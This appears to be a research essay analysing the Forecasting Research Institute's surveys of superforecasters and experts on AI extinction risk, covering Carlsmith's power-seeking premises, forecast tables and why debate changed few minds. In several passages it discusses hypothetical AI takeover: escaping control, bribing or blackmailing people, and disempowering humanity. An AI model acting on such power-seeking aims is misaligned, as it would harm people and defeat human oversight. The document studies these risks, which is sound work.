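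FRI also asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

A typical skeptic therefore expected AI to outperform people at nearly all paid mental work by 2100 and to take charge 350 years later. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear an AI takeover this century, however bad the AI's values might be. But we can't tell from a date of 2450 how likely that person thinks displacement is before 2100. The probability could be one in five or one in a thousand, and FRI didn't ask for it. Displacement also isn't the same as disaster, since some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard it as bad.

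### Robots, unfinished tasks and slow adoption

Rosenberg and colleagues read the skeptics' written reasons for expecting such a long delay and held follow-up calls with three of them. Some skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need people, as with self-driving cars, where the last few difficult situations held up the whole technology. Others thought useful training data might run out. Two expected limited gains from training on more text, and said they would therefore revise their views of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as humans do.

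Skeptics also argued from Moravec's paradox, the observation that engineers have found it easier to automate abstract reasoning than the perception and movement of a small child. They inferred that an AI could be brilliant long before it could do much in the physical world, where it would need physical abilities to accumulate power. Ash doubted that AI could cause extinction without wild advances in robotics, and mentioned how hard it can be to keep machines running.

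Quentin, on the concerned side, replied that people could act for an AI, either willingly or because it had bribed or blackmailed them, and that many of the relevant actions need only computers. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI without robots can't do great harm. It is less convincing about an AI that kills everyone for its own long-term benefit, because such an AI would have reason to keep some people alive to run its power stations and make its chips until robots could replace them.

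The skeptics also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Subtracting these figures from each group's chance that powerful AI is developed at all leaves a chance of about 84% for the concerned group and 70% for the skeptics that it is both developed and widely used. These chances differ by a factor of only 1.2, so outright non-deployment explains almost none of the disagreement about extinction.

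The speed of deployment could matter more. Ash argued that any lethal technology an AI invented would take time to build and adopt, and Blake argued that forecasters underestimate people's attachment to older tools. When FRI asked for the skeptics' best arguments, several concerned participants named slow adoption. Quentin thought the delay in fitting AI into the economy was the most interesting point the skeptics had made, and Zoe wrote that commercialising AI is much harder than developing a good demonstration. Slow adoption gives people time to notice that a system's goals are slightly off and to change them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular correction of this kind kept an incomplete objective from doing lasting damage. A skeptic could therefore think slightly wrong goals are tolerable only because businesses change their habits slowly.

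In a call with Stella, James said that the forecast would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. James expected superintelligent AI to arrive later than people thought, then take some time to become misaligned, and then take a long time to kill everyone. Blake likewise thought that people could probably build an AI that could develop technology capable of causing extinction, but probably not within 77 years.

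Concerned participants expected a much shorter interval between early warning and disaster. Teshi thought human-level AI would soon be followed by AI far beyond expert humans, and that AI would speed up research in a way that hiring more people doesn't. If so, there may be little time to correct a slight error before the system is too powerful to correct. Two people could agree about what values an AI is likely to have and still disagree about the risk of extinction, because one expects decades in which to adjust and the other expects a few months.

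### Trouble over a thousand years

FRI also asked about periods after 2100. These are the median chances that any of the six bad outcomes, from extinction to very low well-being, would occur in each period:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. The concerned group apparently expected the outcome to be decided this century, while the skeptics expected the danger to peak in the next century and continue at a lower level long afterwards.

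Rosenberg, Karger and their co-authors consider this substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods and about a wider range of harms. It counts against the idea that skeptics were calm because they trusted AI to be benign, but it provides little evidence about extinction. Nearly all of the skeptics' 7.6% for the period before 2100 came from misery and population loss, and only about 0.06 percentage points came from extinction. FRI didn't ask about extinction separately for the later periods, so the skeptics' 30% could be mostly dystopia. Part of that 30% also comes from people using AI to do harm, which can happen even if nothing is wrong with the AI's values.

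### Misuse as a comparison

Comparing forecasts of extinction through misuse with forecasts of extinction that an AI causes on its own initiative can help show why a forecaster is skeptical. Doubting that anything could kill everyone should lower a forecaster's estimates for both, while doubting only that AI systems will want people dead should lower the estimate for a hostile AI but not for misuse.

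The concerned group's median is about 17 times the skeptics' for extinction through misuse and 600 times the skeptics' for extinction that a powerful AI causes on purpose. FRI's table gives factors of 17.86 and 800, which imply unrounded skeptic medians of 0.028% and 0.015%. The factor of 17 might reflect the skeptics' general doubt about extinction, and the remaining factor of about 36 might reflect a further doubt about AI aims. On a logarithmic scale, the general doubt would account for about 44% of the disagreement about intentional extinction and the further doubt for about 56%. FRI's unrounded factors give almost the same split.

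But the phrase "further doubt" may be misleading. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction are 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%. People can hardly tell such small probabilities apart, and the skeptics seem to have considered extinction almost equally unlikely whatever its cause. The concerned group thought a powerful AI was 24 times as likely as its users to cause extinction on purpose. Most of the extra factor therefore comes from the concerned group's particular fear of AI aims, and little of it from greater confidence in those aims among the skeptics.

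That fear could also come from beliefs about how powerful AI will become. An AI that acts for itself has to escape human control and defeat everyone who tries to stop it, including people with their own AI systems, whereas a murderer with an AI-designed virus might need to succeed only once. Participants who expected AI to dominate by 2045 would naturally think its own attempt more likely to succeed than participants who expected it to remain a tool until 2450, even if both groups held identical views about how often AI systems would want to kill people.

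The factor of 17 is also an imperfect measure of general doubt, because it includes any disagreement about how many people would want to end humanity and could get a suitable AI. FRI's outcomes exclude one another, so a participant who expects misaligned AI will give misuse a lower probability. Nobody could misuse AI after a misaligned one had killed everyone, and a misaligned AI might refuse orders to kill. If the concerned group would have given misuse 1% rather than 0.5% without these complications, the factor for misuse would be about 33, and general doubt would account for 55% of the disagreement instead of 44%.

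### Misery or extinction

The skeptics gave a 2.5% chance to very low well-being caused mainly by AI acting without human direction, for instance through misalignment, accidents or the side effects of its decisions. The concerned group gave this a 1% chance.

Adding this outcome to the two kinds of extinction that don't involve human intent gives a rough total for grave harm from AI itself of 16% for the concerned group and about 2.5% for the skeptics, a factor of about 6. The groups differ far more over whether that harm would be extinction, which makes up about 94% of the concerned group's total and about 1% of the skeptics', a factor of nearly 80. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 30% of the disagreement about extinction without human intent is over whether AI itself will do grave harm, and 70% is over whether that harm will kill everyone. Including the outcome in which the population falls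 by more than half, which could come from AI or its users, hardly changes these shares.

This might suggest that the groups disagreed more about how much harm slight errors in an AI's values would cause than about how hard good values are to specify. If most of the skeptics' 2.5% came from AI systems with somewhat wrong goals, the skeptics thought such systems could make life wretched but would leave people alive. However, FRI's wording also covers diffuse effects on society, such as technology making people lonelier, which need not involve an AI with its own goals. Whether harm ends in extinction also depends on how powerful the AI is and how hard people are to kill.

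### The difficulty of killing everyone

On the separate question about the death of more than 60% of humanity, Blake gave 1.5%, compared with group medians of 32% and 1%, and explained the answer on the forum on April 18. The question counted any such disaster that would not have happened without AI advances after 2022. For example, terrorists might use AI to make a lethal virus, or AI might upset the balance of power and lead to a nuclear war. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that it would probably be involved in almost any disaster of that size, except something like an asteroid strike. Blake's 1.5% is therefore very weak evidence of Blake's beliefs about AI values, and the same is true of the skeptics' 1% median if other skeptics reasoned in the same way.

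Blake's starting forecast for existential catastrophe was 0.2%, less than a seventh of the 1.5%, partly because Blake thought that even an AI that wanted everyone dead might not kill them by 2100. Such an AI would be practically immortal, Blake argued, so it could sterilise people slowly, over a period much longer than the human lifespans that make 2100 seem a natural deadline.

FRI's moderator gave two reasons for an AI to hurry. The universe is expanding, so resources move out of reach every year, and humans who have built one very capable AI might build another that would compete with it. The first seems a weak reason to kill people within a few decades, since an AI could begin to expand into space while leaving them alone. The second is stronger, but an AI could prevent rivals by taking away people's computers and laboratories. Both reasons also assume an AI that tries to get as much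 as it can, which the moderator admitted might not be the case.

Other AI systems might also help prevent extinction. Kim thought extinction would remain unlikely even after an AI had learned to spread like a virus, because it is hard to achieve and other AIs would help defend people. Stella, a concerned participant, gave the fullest version of this argument when FRI asked for the skeptics' best points. Most stories of extinction assume that one AI is much smarter than all other AIs as well as humans. If progress is smooth, a superintelligent AI might be unable to break into military computers because many systems nearly as capable would try to stop it. A large community of AIs with different interests might uphold existing laws and institutions.

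Those AIs would only need to want different things and to be worse off if order broke down. A skeptic who accepts this argument can believe that no AI will have good values in Yudkowsky's sense and still expect people to survive. The argument fails if the AIs can cooperate more easily with one another than with humans, or if one of them gets far ahead.

Rosenberg and colleagues list the futures that skeptics tended to think likelier than extinction:

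- AI remains a tool, much like the internet.
- AI acts as an agent, but human systems or other AIs control it, or it shares human values.
- People and AI gradually merge.
- AI causes a collapse from which humanity recovers.
- Powerful AI exists, but few people use it.

Only one of these steps mentions values, and even there, controlling the AI would be enough. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, an article from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, gives a similar impression. It lists the pace of change, humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate, and the world's resilience as the main differences in outlook between the two sides.

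### Carlsmith's six premises

FRI's survey asked about outcomes, so any probability for how hard alignment is has to be inferred from it. Another group of superforecasters gave a probability for something very close to that. They were reviewing a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued for concern in six premises, all of them about events by 2070. Each gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In shortened form, they are:

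1. *Timelines.* It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science or strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
2. *Incentives.* People have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they met in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
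4. *High-impact failures.* Because of problems with their objectives, some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. *Disempowerment.* This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe.* The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, which here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

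Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities to get about 5%, an estimate that excludes misuse and that he called subjective and highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the report and estimate the same premises. Carlsmith's follow-up post, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), describes how the superforecasters first worked alone and later challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where some others joined them. They made their last updates in May 2023, while FRI's own project was under way.

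The last column of the table below gives each premise's share of the difference between the two products on a logarithmic scale. A negative share means that the superforecasters were more worried than the experts on that premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
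| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 | 100% |

The alignment premise explains none of the difference, because the superforecasters assigned a higher probability than Carlsmith did to alignment being hard. If they had used his 40%, the product of their estimates would have fallen to about 0.14%, and the two sides would have been further apart.

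Carlsmith's 40% is one person's estimate, and a more worried expert might well give 90%. But the superforecasters gave 58%, so even an expert who was certain that alignment is much harder would differ from them on this premise by a factor of only about 1.7. If the XPT's superforecasters shared this group's view of alignment, the premise could account for at most about a quarter, on a logarithmic scale, of the XPT's eightfold gap in extinction forecasts.

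This limit is an inference from a different exercise, and it isn't strict. A forecaster who gives the premise 58% may think alignment is much harder but manageable, while an expert who gives it 90% may think it is almost hopeless. That disagreement would then appear in their estimates for high-impact failures, because the expert would expect developers to fail far more often.

The premise also differs from specification difficulty as defined here. An AI that never seeks power could still have values that people would reject, such as complete indifference to boredom. Someone could therefore think that good values are nearly impossible to specify but harmless ones are fairly easy. Developers could also meet Carlsmith's standard by limiting what a system can do or where they use it, without improving its values. Even so, these superforecasters' low forecasts did not come from a belief that safe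 AI would be easy to build.

### Where the superforecasters became optimistic

The superforecasters became more optimistic at the fourth premise. Given powerful systems, strong incentives and hard alignment, they put the chance that misdirected power-seeking would do more than about $1 trillion in damage at only 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. This could reflect a belief that a system whose goals were nearly right might do less damage, but the superforecasters may instead have expected developers to test their systems well and refuse to deploy the bad ones.

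The largest disagreement by far was over disempowerment. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the problem would grow until humanity permanently lost power. This seems to reflect mainly their confidence that people could respond to a visible disaster. An AI's goals might also affect this step, because some faulty goals would give it less reason to take over everything, but the published medians don't distinguish between the two explanations.

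The sixth premise, that humanity's potential is lost if AI systems with problematic objectives permanently take power from almost everyone, comes closest to the claim in "Value is Fragile". Carlsmith put the probability at 95%. The superforecasters put it at 40%, so they thought it more likely than not that such a future would fall short of an existential catastrophe. They may have believed that a world run by AI with imperfect values could still be good, which would mean rejecting the view that slight errors are disastrous. Or they may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, in which case 40% would mean only that they expected people to survive. In his post, Carlsmith describes the premise as substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics, and gives this as a reason not to defer to forecasters about it.

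If the third, fourth and sixth premises reflected only the two beliefs about values, which is a generous assumption, those beliefs would account for a factor of about 4.3, or 45% of the difference on a logarithmic scale. All of that comes from the fourth and sixth premises, so it would have to reflect disagreement about the harm from errors more than about the difficulty of avoiding them.

The superforecasters' direct answers complicate these shares, because they gave a 1% chance that all six premises were true, about five times the product of their separate medians. Carlsmith's original forecast was 25 times that product but only 5 times the direct estimate, which is fairly close to the factor of 8 in the XPT. Part of the mismatch could arise because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. People may also underestimate later steps because they fail to imagine fully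 that the earlier ones have already happened. Good Judgment's survey included a question about this problem, which Carlsmith calls the "multi-stage fallacy".

One skeptic in FRI's study had an even larger mismatch. Their answers to Carlsmith's questions multiplied out to about a hundredth of their existing forecast of 0.2%. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because the date was so far away and partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, and they lowered the forecast to 0.1%. That was still about 50 times the product of the steps, so they didn't treat the product as their actual belief.

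Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, AI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than double their 1% estimate for 2070. Like the skeptics in FRI's study, they expected much of the danger to come later.

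## Why months of argument changed few forecasts

Argument between honest, well-informed people ought to bring their estimates closer together. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people must reach the same estimate if they start from the same probabilities and all know what the others now believe and that the others are rational too. The article adds that many people doubt how well the theorem applies to real disputes, partly because people rarely start from the same probabilities.

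Partial changes of mind are common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their beliefs or their opponents'. About 34% described a change, 24% described none and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. In FRI's 2023 study, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, not counting corrections of typing errors, but the medians were still more than a hundredfold apart. Some of the scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas FRI's participants mostly exchanged reasons, which, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, gave them little new evidence about AI.

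If the two sides judged evidence in the same way but could not agree on whether good values are hard to specify, beliefs about AI values helped cause this deadlock. If skeptics rejected the arguments about values because they distrusted that kind of argument, or the people making it, their beliefs about values were a symptom of that distrust. Beliefs about values hardly mattered if the two sides never moved beyond arguing about how powerful AI would become.

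### Complaints about the tournament

After FRI published the XPT results, several readers and participants blamed poor discussion for the lack of agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them. Damien Laird, a participant, noticed that his team wrote fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Another participant recalled that superforecasters and experts began to exchange views only after months of work, when they no longer had to post on the forum.

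Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who would have preferred fewer questions, noticed nobody among the experts who had substantial knowledge of machine learning. He also admitted that he had argued his own view poorly. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten smart people could think recent progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

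McCluskey's account suggests that much of the tournament's argument never reached AI values. Many superforecasters suspected that the latest AI progress would lead to another disappointment, and he couldn't get them to look closely at his reasons for disagreeing. His main success was with someone who was deeply puzzled by how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. This exchange was about AI's capabilities and didn't settle what an AI would want. If other teams were like his, beliefs about AI values had little to do with the deadlock in 2022, but one participant's memory is weak evidence.

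FRI designed the 2023 study partly to test these complaints. It asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, and each spent between 25 and 100 hours in total. Their forecasts still changed very little, so a lack of time and conversation is unlikely to be the main explanation, at least for these people.

But FRI recruited only skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, which excluded any superforecaster whom the tournament had persuaded to go higher. These skeptics had already heard months of argument and kept a low forecast, so superforecasters in general are probably easier to persuade than this group.

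### Could each side state the other's case?

People can still misunderstand each other after 80 hours of talking, so FRI used the best arguments that participants had named in the final survey to compare how each group described its own case with how the other group described it. The descriptions mostly matched.

The skeptics who summarized the concerned case had at least heard the main arguments about AI goals, including the difficulty of alignment. In their summaries, Kim called alignment "unsolved/unsolvable", and Ash wrote that safety would be hard to ensure because it is hard to imagine every possible scenario, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about incomplete lists of values. Blake, apparently writing in the other side's voice, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their failure to explain why instrumental convergence shouldn't be a concern.

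But none of the skeptics' answers that FRI quotes includes Riley's claim that the acceptable values are a narrow target. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. "Alignment is hard" could rest on any of these. It might mean that acceptable values are hard to define, that present methods don't work, that small errors cause disasters, or that a future without certain values would be worthless. Someone can repeat the phrase correctly without knowing which meaning the other person has in mind.

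Vincent, a concerned participant, accurately described the skeptics' view of slight errors. He wrote on their behalf that it is difficult to get from "somewhat misaligned" to "kills literally everyone". But the concerned group's version of the skeptics' case matched the skeptics' own less closely on what AI systems would want. FRI lists the lack of evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people as a separate argument in the skeptics' own case, but not in the concerned group's version. Zoe and Yael mentioned motives only while explaining why it would be hard to kill everyone. The concerned group may have underestimated how much some skeptics' confidence depended on AI having no reason to kill.

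The skeptics also emphasised caution much more than the concerned group did. Claire, for example, wrote that people should prepare for the worst because nobody knows what general AI could do. Someone can accept this argument without raising their forecast, because it concerns how much is at stake, whereas the concerned group was claiming that the disaster was fairly likely.

The test has other limits. FRI's own researchers judged whether the summaries matched, and the answers they judged were a sentence or two long. They asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether the other side had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied or worse. Some participants added that the other side had misunderstood their arguments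 or the facts.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. In a harder test, skeptics would write a full defence of the narrow-target argument, and concerned readers would try to tell it from one written by someone who believed it. Even if the readers couldn't, that would only show that the skeptics understood the argument. The skeptics could still have thought it was wrong, or accepted that alignment is hard and forecast low risk for other reasons, as Good Judgment's superforecasters apparently did.

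### Theory and slow change

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Many skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would soon wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while many concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent.

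The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake told Wesley that the individual points weren't worthless, but that theories usually fail in practice unless they have a solid basis in something like mathematics. Gus had followed the arguments for instrumental convergence and doubted that the two sides would ever settle them. Discussing thought experiments at college had left Gus highly skeptical of them. Blake compared the concerned group's scenarios to the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000.

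A skeptic who holds such a standard can remain unpersuaded by the argument for a narrow target without believing that the target is wide. The argument has several steps: human values have many parts, training will miss some of them, a powerful AI will pursue the rest too far, and people won't be able to stop it. The skeptic may find each step plausible and still distrust the whole, because long arguments about new technology have often turned out wrong. They then return to their original forecast, and may have no opinion about whether most AI values would be fine.

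A skeptic of this kind may take the argument fairly seriously. Suppose someone starts from a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe, based on how slowly things usually change, and then hears an argument that supports 20%. If they average the two probabilities, they reach 0.12% by giving the argument only about 0.6% of the weight. If they instead average the logarithms of the odds, a common way to combine very different probabilities, they reach 0.12% by giving it about 32%. (The starting figure is invented, and the weights are not FRI's.) So we can't tell from a low forecast alone how seriously someone took the argument.

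A single probability can't distinguish these two people. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends also asking how strong the evidence for an AI risk is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. A skeptic who thinks good AI values are a wide target should say the evidence against the danger is strong, while one who merely distrusts theory should say the evidence is weak both ways. FRI didn't ask these questions, but Gus's and Blake's remarks sound more like the second skeptic's. Their doubt that the target is narrow seems to come from a standard of evidence they apply generally.

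Some skeptics applied the standard unevenly. Dean's claim that AI will absorb human values from human writing is also a theory about systems that don't yet exist, and so is Kim's claim that the AIs most able to exterminate people would have the least need to do so. Members of the concerned group also drew on history, pointing out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

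Blake answered with the example of cockroaches. People kill them in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every one on Earth, and most live nowhere near people. This is a fair reply to the idea that a more intelligent species will want the others dead. It doesn't help much against the concerned group's usual worry, because nobody set out to exterminate most of the species that humans have wiped out. Those species were in the way, were useful, or lived somewhere that people wanted.

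Rosenberg and colleagues treat such starting points as disagreements that go beyond AI, but the choice of comparison depends on beliefs about AI values. Developers train their AI systems and can test them, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans would care about. The comparison with extinct mammals therefore fits AI best if developers fail to give it much concern for people. The comparison with earlier technologies fits best if AI has no troublesome goals of its own, since steam engines and computers had none. Someone who changed their mind about how hard good values are to specify might also come to find a different comparison natural. For such participants, beliefs about values could be a cause of the deadlock, even though the disagreement looks like one of general outlook.

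The same outlook may have mattered in the XPT. McCluskey thought he could see why someone who got their information from headlines would distrust the latest progress, since they would think AI had been overhyped for 75 years and had always seemed about 30 years away. This argument also relies on past experience, but it concerns how soon AI will be powerful, so it could keep a forecast low whatever the forecaster thought about AI values.

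### Whose change of mind would matter

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, each group's most informative one was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the concerned group this was the question about the five alignment researchers. For the skeptics it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more, compared with about 0.4% in 2022. The medians for that question were:

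| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that superforecasters reach 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Forecast of existential catastrophe if they do | 28% | 1% |
| Forecast if they don't | 16.67% | 0.02% |
| VOI as a share of the maximum possible | 0.43% | 1.15% |

The 1.15% share was the highest for any question the skeptics answered about events by 2030. It also exceeded the share for each of the other questions in about three-quarters of FRI's redrawn groups, so it was one of the few results for the skeptics that didn't look like chance.

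The forecasts behind it are striking. Take a skeptic who gives existential catastrophe a 0.10% chance, gives superforecasters a 5% chance of changing their minds, and would go to 1% if they did. The possibility that superforecasters become worried contributes 5% of 1%, or 0.05 percentage points, which is half of this person's whole forecast. If superforecasters don't change their minds, the forecast should fall to about 0.05%. (This calculation treats the group's medians as one person's answers and is not FRI's. The median of 0.02% in the table must come partly from other people.)

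The median skeptic would raise their own forecast only to 1%, even after hearing that the typical superforecaster had reached at least 5%, so the skeptics didn't plan simply to copy their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated other people's changes of mind as a sign that something important had happened by 2030. If people whose reasoning you trust become worried, they have probably seen evidence that would worry you too, but you learn less when the people changing their minds are ones whose reasoning you already doubt.

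The concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters' views, but the median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. This may be partly because a skeptic who never shared the researchers' fears has little reason to change their forecast when those fears fade. FRI didn't ask what skeptics would do if well-known researchers became much more worried, which would have been a more useful question.

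A superforecaster might reach 5% because AI had advanced quickly, because governments had failed to respond, or because AI systems had turned out to have bad goals. The question doesn't specify a reason, so the skeptics' answers aren't direct evidence of their beliefs about AI values. But trust could affect those beliefs indirectly. Few generalists can judge for themselves whether a training method gives an AI the intended goals, so they must rely partly on specialists. Stella's argument that many competent people had worked on safety and made little progress persuades only someone who trusts those people to recognize progress.

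The Good Judgment superforecasters put Carlsmith's premise that alignment is hard at 58%, higher than Carlsmith himself did. If distrust of specialists were enough to block the argument about values, superforecasters should generally have rejected that premise. Distrust may therefore have contributed more to disagreement about whether AI could defeat humanity than to disagreement about whether developers would give it good values.

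### Worry about everything

A general tendency to expect disaster would explain why XPT participants who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about biological and nuclear risks. It would also explain why arguments about AI changed so few forecasts, since the tendency doesn't depend on any particular claim about AI.

Comparing AI with nuclear war makes this more plausible than it seems from the raw figures. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, and that the difference was much larger for AI. That is true in percentage points. The two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 differ by 2.62 points for AI but only about 0.48 points for nuclear war (0.55% for experts and 0.074% for superforecasters). But the ratios are nearly the same, with the experts' median about 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4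 times for nuclear war.

AI values play no part in the danger from missiles. If experts and superforecasters differed almost as much over that danger, in relative terms, as they did over AI, beliefs about AI values may not be needed to explain the size of the gap on AI. This is one of the stronger pieces of evidence against attributing a large share of that gap to the two beliefs.

The comparison isn't decisive, because similar ratios can have different causes. The nuclear median comes from nuclear specialists and the AI median from AI specialists, so it doesn't show that the same people were pessimistic about everything. People who choose to study a danger probably think it is serious before they start, and each field may also have its own reasons for concern. AI specialists could be eight times as worried as superforecasters because of their beliefs about values, while nuclear specialists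 could be seven times as worried because of their beliefs about how leaders behave in a crisis.

Personality might link the separate fields. In the 2023 study, the skeptics tended to spend more time on each question, meet more deadlines and answer more emails, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. FRI didn't measure either trait, and the skeptics could also have spent more time because superforecasters tend to take such projects seriously.

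The superforecasters were also concerned about AI. When FRI asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Gus regarded a 1% risk as high, and Blake thought that 1% and 25% chances of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response. A skeptic can thus agree with much of the concerned group's practical advice and still see no need to change a forecast.

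The estimates may also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a survey of the public that FRI described in its tournament report, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of rare events. One FRI employee, giving a personal view, thought the wording had probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters were more used to probabilities. But even a small part of the effect in the public survey could be as large as the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

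### Forecasts without feedback

Karger and colleagues explain the XPT's lack of agreement by arguing that people are less careful about being right when nobody will find out that they were wrong. The result would be puzzling if participants had weighed every clue as ideal reasoners, they argue, but it is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when the result was less likely to embarrass them.

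To support this, they point out that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These proponents also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. FRI could measure this because participants had predicted other people's forecasts for reciprocal scoring. Researchers call accuracy at such predictions intersubjective accuracy.

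The first part of the pattern also fits a sincere belief that good values are a narrow target. Slightly wrong values do little harm in a weak AI, because people can correct it or switch it off, and become dangerous only in a powerful one. Someone who expects powerful AI after 2040 should therefore give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Confirmation bias would produce the same forecasts. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether proponents' forecasts rose for the dates when they expected powerful AI or for any date when they were less likely to be proved wrong.

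Beliefs about AI values less easily explain why people overestimate how worried others are. McCluskey forgot that intelligent people thought AI was hype, which shows one way this can happen. Someone who mostly talks to people with similar views will overestimate how widely others share them, whether or not the views are true. An expert who expects agreement may also fail to prepare a good argument for those who disagree.

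Skeptics face the same temptation, since nobody will check a forecast of 0.1% for 2100 either. Eleven people who had publicly taken the skeptical side for two months had some reason to defend it. The tournament's teams may have created similar loyalties in 2022, as one participant suspected. If both sides reasoned this way, each would have noticed the weak points in the other's claims about AI values and overlooked those in its own. Their stated beliefs about values would then mostly result from which side they were on.

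The Unjournal commissioned several public reviews of the tournament report, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later used an AI model to compare the reviews with the journal article. According to that comparison, FRI did not take up several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and tests. Such tests matter for claims about the strongest proponents of AI risk, because the tournament had only about thirty AI experts and the proponents may have been a small group.

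### What did change forecasts

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the collaboration's work. The participants' explanations of why they changed their beliefs are the most direct evidence of which arguments worked. FRI published every participant's first and last forecast of existential catastrophe. The table leaves out the six people who kept the same number and the one who corrected a typing error.

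| Group | First and last forecast | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65%, 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| Concerned | 60%, 30% | Growing public and political attention |
| Concerned | 25%, 20% | People took the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9%, 17.5% | *Homo sapiens* was less deadly to other human species than thought |
| Concerned | 21%, 18% | Regulation now seemed likely to help |
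| Concerned | 4%, 2.4% | None |
| Skeptic | 3%, 2% | Up for instrumental convergence, then down because regulation might stall AI |
| Skeptic | 1.5%, 1% | Consistency with calculations on another question |
| Skeptic | 0.4%, 1.1% | A dangerous transition, and AI that might not care about people |
| Skeptic | 0.2%, 0.1% | Had been hedging upwards |
| Skeptic | 0.1%, 0.12% | Uncertain progress, and AI too useful to keep out of risky settings |
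| Skeptic | 0.1%, 0.2% | The question's definition, developers' own fears and unknown dangers |
| Skeptic | 0.1%, 0.02% | An unexplained fall, then a doubling because most others were higher |
| Skeptic | 0.05%, 0.07% | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001%, 0.0001% | Likely to raise the forecast later anyway |

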